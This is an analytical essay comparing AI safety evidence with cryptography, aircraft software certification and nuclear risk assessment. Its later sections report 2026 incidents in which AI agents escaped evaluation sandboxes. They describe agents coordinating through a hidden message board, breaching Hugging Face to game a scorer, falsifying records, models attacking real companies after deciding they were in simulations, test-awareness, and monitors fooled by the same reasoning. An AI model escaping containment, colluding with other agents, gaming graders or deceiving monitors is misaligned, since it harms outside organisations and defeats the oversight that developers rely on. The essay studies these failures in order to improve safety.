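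Nobody was relying on HAWK to protect real data. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, took this as evidence that the evaluation process had worked. It did work, but if two years of human review missed a flaw that an AI found in 60 hours, surviving a similar review is now weaker evidence that other designs are secure. The Hacker News (2026) reports on a benchmark in which each of five AI models broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes.

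### The factoring records and the December warning

In 1991, a company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two large primes. In September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits (862 bits). According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, it was the first to be factored since RSA-250 in 2020, and one of the researchers who factored RSA-250 expected it to need about three times as much computing. The magazine found no clear sign that Lu had used AI, whereas kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credited AI agents and graphics processors (GPUs).

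Sixteen days later, Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*, having found them with Claude. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying the factors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to run on GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site, also lists an 895-bit number, RSA-270, as factored in 2026.

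RSA keys in use normally have at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one with the best published method would take about a trillion GPU-years and be about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896. The site attributes factoring records to faster engineering rather than a mathematical break. In November, Google DeepMind's agents found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit keys, an older size, but *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) still described 2,048-bit keys as secure.

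Such estimates depend on the best published method. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some systems that protect the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, withheld their methods, and did not name the systems. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another common type, were affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The trillion-GPU-year figure may therefore be far too high, and outsiders can't check whether it is.

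The recommended replacements have also lost some support. Two of NIST's main post-quantum standards use structured lattices, whose regular patterns make them efficient. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems of this type. CIRG found that the attack would take more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards, far more than earlier attacks. But the attack implies that enlarging these lattices in a certain way would increase security much more slowly than expected. CIRG still advises people to switch to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less work.

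### Comparing a cipher with an AI system

Cryptographers can define security in a few lines. In one common definition, an attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives the encrypted form of one picked at random, and tries to guess which it is. The cipher is secure if the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is barely above one half. Nobody has a comparable definition of "harmless" for a general-purpose AI, although a narrower rule, such as one about payments, can be this precise.

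Even a precise definition can omit something important. The one-time pad keeps a message perfectly secret but doesn't prevent a stranger from changing it. If someone flips the first bit of the scrambled text 1101 on its way to the receiver, the receiver will read 0011 instead of 1011. Cryptographers therefore added a separate requirement for detecting changes. They could do so because they understood clearly what had gone wrong, and that is harder to understand when an AI gives subtly bad advice.

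The largest difference is that AI developers have no known equivalent of a longer key, which makes an attacker's work much harder for little extra computation. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key adds four rounds to the usual ten and multiplies the number of possible keys by 3.4 × 10^38. If attackers' computers become a thousand times faster, ten more bits cancel the gain. Adding monitors to an AI system helps this much only if their errors are independent. If each monitor independently misses 10% of harmful actions, three together miss only 0.1%. But if 2% of harmful actions fool every monitor for the same reason, no number of monitors will bring the figure below 2%. A more capable model may also be better at getting past the monitors.

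A cipher also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, so a year of good results is weaker evidence about the model than a year of failed attacks is about a cipher. A cipher's adversary is a person outside the system, and improving the cipher doesn't make her cleverer. If an AI model is itself the adversary, it may have access to the tools meant to restrain it.

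Developers can apply Shannon's pessimistic assumption to AI by supposing that the model knows every safeguard, and then asking what still protects people. In cryptography, the protection is a key, which is small, random and easy to replace. For an AI agent, it might be choosing at random, after the agent has acted, which actions a person will review. This protects against less than a key does, because a reviewer who checks one action in ten has a 90% chance of missing any single harmful action, and a review after the event may come too late.

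Failures are often easier to confirm in cryptography than in AI. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so a sceptic can pick a random key and see whether the attack recovers it. Anthropic's result on AES can't be run this way, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident in a method the model had found in a week. Many claims about AI misbehaviour are more like the AES result, because people have to interpret what a model did and why.

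But cryptographers don't always notice a failure in time to repair it, because an enemy who can read encrypted traffic leaves no trace in it. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses they found had always existed, and nobody can rule out that someone else found them first. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and a new cipher won't protect those copies. Replacement is also slow. Anthropic and OpenAI expect their own move to new algorithms to last into the first half of 2027, even after bringing it forward by years. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies have until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys and until 2031 to change their signatures.

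An AI company can within minutes switch off a model that runs on its own servers, whereas replacing a broken cipher can take longer because millions of devices may depend on it. But the company can't recall a model whose parameters people have already downloaded, or undo what an agent has done.

### How much optimism the comparison supports

The optimistic case starts from the fact that encryption remained useful after Shannon's theorem. Cryptographers gave up protection against an enemy with unlimited computing power, which no real enemy has, and in return got short keys that people can use for years. They have never proved that these keys are secure, yet encryption has protected an enormous amount of commerce and private conversation. This is a good answer to the argument that a system without a proof of safety must be uncontrollable. The events of 2026 add some support. Researchers found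 the flaws in HAWK before anyone used it, and AI could help examine AI safeguards in the same way.

Some of this protection carries over to AI, because developers use cryptography to sign approvals, restrict access and protect a model's parameters from theft. Those safeguards can be as strong as the ciphers behind them, but they don't help if an agent misuses legitimate access.

Optimism is harder to justify for the rest of an AI system. Cryptographers search for problems that seem hard to solve and build only on those. They can discard a design that looks doubtful, as they did with SIKE and HAWK, and lose little except time. An AI developer wants a system that can do thousands of different tasks, and accepts whatever internal structure training produces. Companies also replace models too often for any of them to receive the 25 years of attack that AES has had.

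Cryptographers calculate the small probability in the definition of computational security by counting keys, assuming that no shortcut exists. A developer who claims that an agent will cause serious harm less than once in a billion sessions has nothing similar to count. The figure has to come from tests, experience or an argument about the design, and a numerical safety target is only as credible as that evidence.

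Developers can still copy some of the practices that made unproved ciphers trustworthy. They can publish a safeguard's design, pay outsiders to attack it, and treat a successful attack on a weakened version as a warning. The hardest practice to copy is having a replacement ready. When the NSA told organisations in December 2026 to move quickly from older algorithms, it could direct them to standards that cryptographers had spent most of a decade preparing. A company that finds a flaw in its main safeguard for an AI agent may have nothing to replace it with, and would then have to restrict the agent or switch it off.

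## Aircraft and reactor failures too rare to test for

Cryptographers can calculate a tiny chance of failure by counting keys, but engineers who write software for aircraft have nothing similar to count. The usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't show that they have met it because they would have to test for far longer than anyone can, not because of undecidability.

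### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with a small probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This equals 5% when pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians treat n trials without a failure as support, with 95% confidence, for a true failure rate below 3/n. If the rate were higher, n trials would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule and recommended it for more than 30 trials. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication may still have a true complication rate of 3%.

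How confident someone should be after a test with no failures also depends on what they believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no opinion. If a program has run 1,000 hours without failing, this observer should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000. To give it a 50% chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer must already have seen it run a billion hours without failing. Anyone who reaches that confidence after a much shorter test must have mostly held it before the test began.

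### One failure in a billion flight hours

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target comes from a limit of one accident per 10 million hours for a large aircraft. If about 100 different failure conditions could each cause an accident, each condition may occur at most once in a billion hours. This target isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in just one critical system, according to a calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini.

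By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours to support the target. That would take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines about 340 years. The fleet in the example would fly about 100 million hours in its lifetime. Even with no failures, those hours would support only an upper limit of 3 failures per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target.

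Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

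The two NASA researchers also examined some shortcuts. If a system is idle most of the time, testers can skip the gaps between inputs. For a system that receives one input a day, running each input in a tenth of a second cuts the testing time from over a million years to 1.3 years. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has no idle time to skip.

Another shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli studied, the chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Extending this trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

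Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that rarely cause failures remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long failure-free run before they can trust the repaired program.

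Both papers concluded that testing could not establish such low failure rates for complex software before it entered service. Littlewood and Strigini still held this view 18 years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had by then made much longer simulated tests possible, but testers had more reason to doubt that the simulator and the program that checked the results were correct. How low a failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do, so the two researchers also rejected a common reading of their work, that nobody can ever demonstrate a rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000.

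### How regulators approved the software anyway

Regulators allowed the aircraft to fly without a measured failure rate for their software. DO-178, the main standard for aviation software, set no numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters did not trust the available ways of estimating them. It specified good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini described this as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

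Some engineers have since cited their arguments to defend the standard, saying that nobody could do better. Others would stop using probabilities for software altogether. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. They argue that a regulator choosing between two sets of practices has to ask which would lead to fewer accidents, and that this is a question about probability.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for makers of large aircraft, describes the rest of the regulators' approach. Designers must assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely, and make sure that its failure won't be catastrophic. They can use backup systems, physical separation, crew warnings and safety margins, and they usually need more than one. For complex electronics and software, they add "development assurance", a planned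 series of checks for mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The FAA began assigning numerical probabilities to system failures in 1982, and it says these should supplement engineering judgement rather than replace it.

Manufacturers also rely on service experience. If a new design changes little, the old design's record is good evidence about it. But that record can mislead, because it contains only what has happened so far. US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

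Airlines now have roughly one fatal accident in several million flights, so the approach as a whole has worked well, but that doesn't prove that any particular program meets the one-in-a-billion target. Designers use the target mainly to decide how many layers of protection to build, and the accident record shows that the layers together have usually been enough.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The same process approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

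Boeing had carried out the required safety assessment. It classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. With that classification, the rules allowed a design that relied on one sensor. The FAA, which had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees, certified the aircraft.

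The assumption about pilots was wrong, because they had to deal with several alarms at once and, before the first crash, hadn't been told that MCAS existed. More tests of the sensor would not have revealed this mistake. One failed sensor led to the loss of an aircraft, which the rule about single failures is meant to prevent.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before the software was ready. A regulator can therefore have a usable estimate of a risk and still act too late.

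Congress passed a law in 2020 that tightened aircraft certification. The FAA's 2024 guidance carries out one of the law's instructions, to make manufacturers clearly document how systems can fail and how quickly they assume pilots would respond. An AI company makes a similar assumption if it relies on an employee to notice that an agent is about to do something harmful. It can test this by inserting harmful requests among ordinary ones and counting how many the employee approves.

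### Programs that fail together

Since nobody can show that one program is reliable enough, engineers have tried using several. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system follows the majority. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given run. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 in a trillion per run, or 1 in 100 million per hour. Testers can measure the one-in-a-million rates, so this seems to get around the problem, as long as the programs do fail independently.

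This calculation depends entirely on independence. Without it, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Engineers also cannot establish independence by watching for shared failures. Suppose that each program fails once in 100,000 hours and that two of them fail together once in 10 million. That is about a thousand times more often than they would if they were independent, but engineers could test the system for 100 years and probably never see a shared failure.

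*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption on programs with higher failure rates. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on the same million cases.

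Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if programs with those failure rates had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting one of the ways three points can lie on a line. The shared faults that the researchers examined first all involved programs from both universities, so working in different places hadn't prevented them.

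Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other problems and did not show N-version programming to be useless. They suggested that the faults the programs shared might be the hardest to find by testing. If so, testing each program separately would remove many of the faults that voting could have handled anyway, and leave the shared ones.

Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Say 1% of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a random 10% of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. They actually both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000.

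AI-written programs also tend to fail on the same cases. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

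Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419, because the other two members of a group could outvote one very bad program. But voting helped much less with the shared mistake, because two programs that made it could outvote a third that didn't. About 40% of the single programs failed on more than 100 cases, and so did about 31% of the groups.

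*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 12 language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among programs achieved less than half of the improvement it would have achieved if their failures had been independent, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

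These results matter to any AI company that stacks safeguards, such as a trained refusal, a filter and a monitor. The company can't multiply their individual failure rates to get the failure rate of the whole stack, particularly if it built all three from the same model. The FAA's definition of a "single failure" includes any set of failures that nobody can show to be independent. By that standard, two monitors built on one model count as one monitor until the company has evidence that they miss different things. It can test for this by attacking the complete stack and recording how often all the safeguards fail together. The rule of three applies to these tests too, so a thousand attacks without a breach support only the claim that fewer than 0.3% of attacks of that kind would succeed.

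### Event trees and reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of accidents too rare to observe by breaking them down into more common events, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. It often begins with an event tree, which starts from an initial problem and branches according to whether each safety system works.

For example, suppose that a reactor loses its outside power supply once in 20 years, that its backup generators fail to start one time in 1,000, and that engineers then fail to restore power in time one time in ten. This path would damage the core 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 times a year, or once in 200,000 years. Analysts calculate this figure for every path they can think of and add the results to get the core-damage frequency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per reactor in 10,000 years of operation. International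 guidance has recommended the same figure for existing plants and one in 100,000 years for new ones.

Software is hard to include in such a tree. Littlewood and Strigini reported that British nuclear guidelines never let analysts assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers can support that rate with about 30,000 failure-free tests, if the tests resemble real emergencies. A protection system that has to be more reliable than this needs separate safeguards. The system at Sizewell B, a British plant, needed a failure probability of one in 10 million. On paper, a designer could reach this by pairing software that fails once in 10,000 demands with separate equipment that fails once in 1,000, but only if the two fail independently.

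It is hard to say how accurate the predictions have been. A US study in 1975 estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have now operated for roughly that long, with three major core-damage accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, not counting smaller accidents at some early reactors. If the 1975 estimate were right, we would expect one such accident over that period, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%. The comparison is rough because the study covered US designs, which differed greatly from the reactor at Chernobyl.

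But three reactors melted down at Fukushima, bringing the total to five damaged reactors. If reactors failed independently, the chance of five or more would be only about 0.4%. The Fukushima failures were not independent, because a single tsunami flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment of several reactors at once. An event tree that multiplied the failure rates of separate generators would have greatly underestimated this risk.

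The method is more reliable for finding weak points than for estimating the total risk. The 1975 study drew attention to small leaks and human error when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open, and became serious after operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow of cooling water. An AI company could draw a similar tree for an agent that makes payments and learn which safeguard matters most, even if it didn't trust the total estimate.

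### A million clean runs of an AI model

Suppose a company runs an AI agent a million times and finds no serious failure. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below 3 in a million. If customers then use the agent a billion times, the evidence is compatible with up to about 3,000 serious failures. To support a rate below one in a billion, the company would need three billion runs without a serious failure.

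Computers can run many tests at once, so the testing wouldn't take 340,000 years, but at ten cents a run it would cost $300 million. Someone also has to check each run for failures. If an automated checker misses half of all failures at random, the company needs twice as many runs, but if it misses one kind of failure every time, no number of runs will provide evidence about that kind.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose AI system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. Tests indeed cannot guarantee safety, and Agarwal's bound on queries relies on a similar gap between tested and untested inputs. But the rule of three works for any number of possible inputs, as long as the tests are a random sample of those the system will meet. Obtaining such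 a sample is the harder problem for AI companies.

Small differences between the tests and real use can matter a lot. If only 1,000 of the million test runs involved payments, they support a failure rate for payments below 0.3%. If customers use the agent for payments in 10% of a billion sessions, that rate would mean up to 300,000 failed payments, a hundred times the earlier figure for all failures. Customers' sessions also aren't independent, because once one person discovers a prompt that defeats a safeguard, thousands of others can copy it.

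If a model recognises tests, even tests that copy real requests exactly may give the wrong answer. In peralice's experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, a developer who always included the line about a benchmark would have underestimated the rate of cheating almost fivefold, and more runs would have made that wrong figure more precise. The error can also be an overestimate, as it was for the agents that Hsu and Arnesen studied. The rule of three does not correct for either error.

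How much evidence is lost depends on which tests the model recognises. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts were affected. Suppose the same share of a million clean runs gave the company no evidence. If the remaining 570,000 were a fair sample, the limit would rise only from 3 to 5.3 failures in a million. They may not be, because a scenario that offers a model an unusual chance to do serious harm is often the easiest to recognise as a test. If the model recognised 999 in every 1,000 of those scenarios and behaved well each time, a million clean runs of them would include only 1,000 useful ones.

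Aircraft software doesn't behave better because an inspector is watching, so aviation has no established method for handling systems that might. Navaie mentions this difference as one of several between AI and other high-risk engineering, and treats the one-in-a-billion figure as an analogy rather than a target for AI. AI companies lack the accident statistics, clearly defined failures and stable conditions that would give such a number a precise meaning.

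A good record with earlier models is also limited evidence that a new one is safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases, this gives about a 92% chance that the eleventh will be safe. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, but a company usually releases a new model because it can do more.

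Real use provides better evidence because it shows how the agent behaves in the conditions it actually faces. A company could release an agent to a few customers, limit the size of each payment it can make, and count the failures before expanding access. Littlewood and Strigini describe a comparable option for other software, in which regulators set weaker requirements at the start of a system's life and openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk. The company would have to detect failures reliably, and early customers may not resemble later ones. Because the company would be learning from harm to real people, this approach is reasonable only for failures small enough to repair, such as a $50 payment that a bank can reverse. It would not be reasonable for failures such as an agent publishing instructions for making a weapon, because the company couldn't undo even the first one.

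## The 2026 breaches of AI test environments

AI companies test a model's most dangerous abilities in a sandbox, where failures should harm nobody. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real organisations' systems during such tests. These cases are a way to check whether containment fails in practice for the reasons given in the theorems.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program to obtain a secret string that proves it got in. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it puts on its products. The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents could install software through a shared internal service with limited internet access. OpenAI had "tested and validated"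 the sandbox, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents combined several previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the attack came from agents running a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If each of 10,000 isolated agents has one chance in 10,000 of finding a way out, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If agents can share what they find, the others can then use the same way out.

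OpenAI found that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

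Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools, and disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not find the agents until July 19, when an alert about unusual activity in the company's own systems led to them. The staff connected the two incidents a day later.

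OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet when it shouldn't have. On June 27, responders traced an alert from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the evaluation. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

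### What the agents' reasoning showed

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that agents with impossible tasks often began looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

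Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Großmann quotes the reasoning of one: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it had no authorisation, then carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO". Some refused to take part, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

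METR's investigation was independent but limited. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact non-public information, and the investigators relied on what they called "often-unreliable" AI agents to read most of the transcripts. The investigators found that about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale false records of what an agent had done. The agents' reasoning suggested that these records were meant to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed to falsify records had changed the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless METR was reading different logs.

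OpenAI shut down the research model, removed the shared service from the test environment and moved high-risk code into more isolated virtual machines. It now requires automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning when it evaluates its strongest models. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

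According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, so it is weaker evidence about attacks nobody has seen yet.

### Anthropic's open connections

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations during six of those runs. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Claude used only basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

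Before these incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found one more incident of similar severity, which Anthropic had already identified in August.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real.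 A third model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it revised this view and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and strengthened the signs that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of one task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

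Anthropic still believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented all four incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real evaluation begins.

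In October, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). In response, it suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

### A proof before deployment

Kang and Kim connect the OpenAI incident to the halting problem. A sandbox is safe only if no input leads to an escape after any number of steps. No set of passed tests can establish that. They conclude that a sandbox that has passed its tests but has not been proven safe is at best a "lucky guesser".

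Even a very good AI can't guarantee that a developer finds every flaw first if its search has to stop at some point. Kang and Kim consider a search in which an AI proposes attacks on a program, a checker runs each one, and the search gives up after a set number of failures. Any attack it reports is real. But like any procedure that always gives an answer, the search must be wrong about infinitely many programs, here by reporting "none found" for unsafe ones. This is true however the AI chooses its proposals, whether it tries every attack in order or has learned from every attack ever written.

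This result is about all programs, but a company has to defend only one sandbox. Kang and Kim accept that a better search finds more flaws for the same effort. Such a search could make a particular sandbox much safer, but that improvement would not count as assurance under their definition, which requires a proof. Without one, a sandbox that has survived a million attacks is no more assured than one that has survived a single attack. A company choosing between them needs a measure that distinguishes them.

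The breaches also count against the objection that a sandbox can simply block forbidden actions without predicting what an agent will do. Blocking works only if every path out goes through the part that does the blocking, and in July one path didn't. If engineers can list all the paths, they can check each one, and the remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the real system.

Kang and Kim recommend designing any system that contains an agent so that the system can be proved safe before deployment, as the builders of verified software such as seL4 do. They admit that this moves the risk into the proof's assumptions, and that a valid proof would not have prevented the July escape if it had relied on the testers' misunderstanding of the shared service.

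### Ordinary faults

The companies' own accounts also support a simpler explanation, that the breaches came from ordinary mistakes with standard fixes. Anthropic's partner left a connection open. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, ran them without its usual monitors, and restarted the evaluations after finding that agents had taken over a shared service.

Imagining a perfect checker for all programs helps show how much the theorem explains. Anthropic wouldn't have needed it, because trying to open an outside website from inside the environment would have revealed the problem in seconds. OpenAI might have benefited, but only if someone had included the shared service in the check. The agents found the flaws in that service, so OpenAI could have had the same models look for them first.

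The events of early July are better evidence for Kang and Kim's argument. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found, and agents got out by another route within days. A list of repaired flaws is a poor guide to how many remain, particularly when thousands of capable agents are looking for them.

The simpler explanation also fits the test environments better than it fits the models. An engineer can close a connection and confirm that it is closed. But Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and its newer models still misbehaved in about 30% of simulated runs. These problems persist because developers don't know how to train the behaviour away completely, not because of undecidability.

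### Predictions and remedies

Kang and Kim's argument implies that the next breach of a tested sandbox will come through something the tests didn't cover. If the sandbox has a correct proof, the breach will come through one of the proof's assumptions. Almost any breach would fit this prediction, and it doesn't indicate how often breaches will happen.

If ordinary faults are to blame, breaches should become rarer as companies check their connections, run monitors and act on alerts, and investigators should trace most of the remaining breaches to familiar kinds of mistake. A breach of a sandbox whose operators had taken all these precautions would count heavily against this prediction. Early evidence mildly supports it. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations, it found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox to reach something off limits. It found several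 misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

Neither account would have predicted every incident. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. The problem Anthropic disclosed in October also involved agents misusing access to real websites. An agent that already has access doesn't need to escape, so neither a proof that escape is impossible nor a better-sealed sandbox would help. Developers would need a precise rule for what an agent may do on someone else's website, or a model that respects the owner's restrictions without such a rule.

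Monitoring is a safeguard for agents that need access, but a monitor can make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's false argument that it was in a simulation. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal, which means the same false argument shouldn't be able to defeat more than one of them.

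Both explanations are reasons to give agents fewer ways out. If a sandbox has three connections to the outside, engineers can check each one and perhaps prove that the software controlling them works. That is much harder for a large package service built by another company, so it makes sense to remove the service, as OpenAI did. But suspending live internet access makes tests less realistic, so a company learns less about how its agents will behave on real websites.

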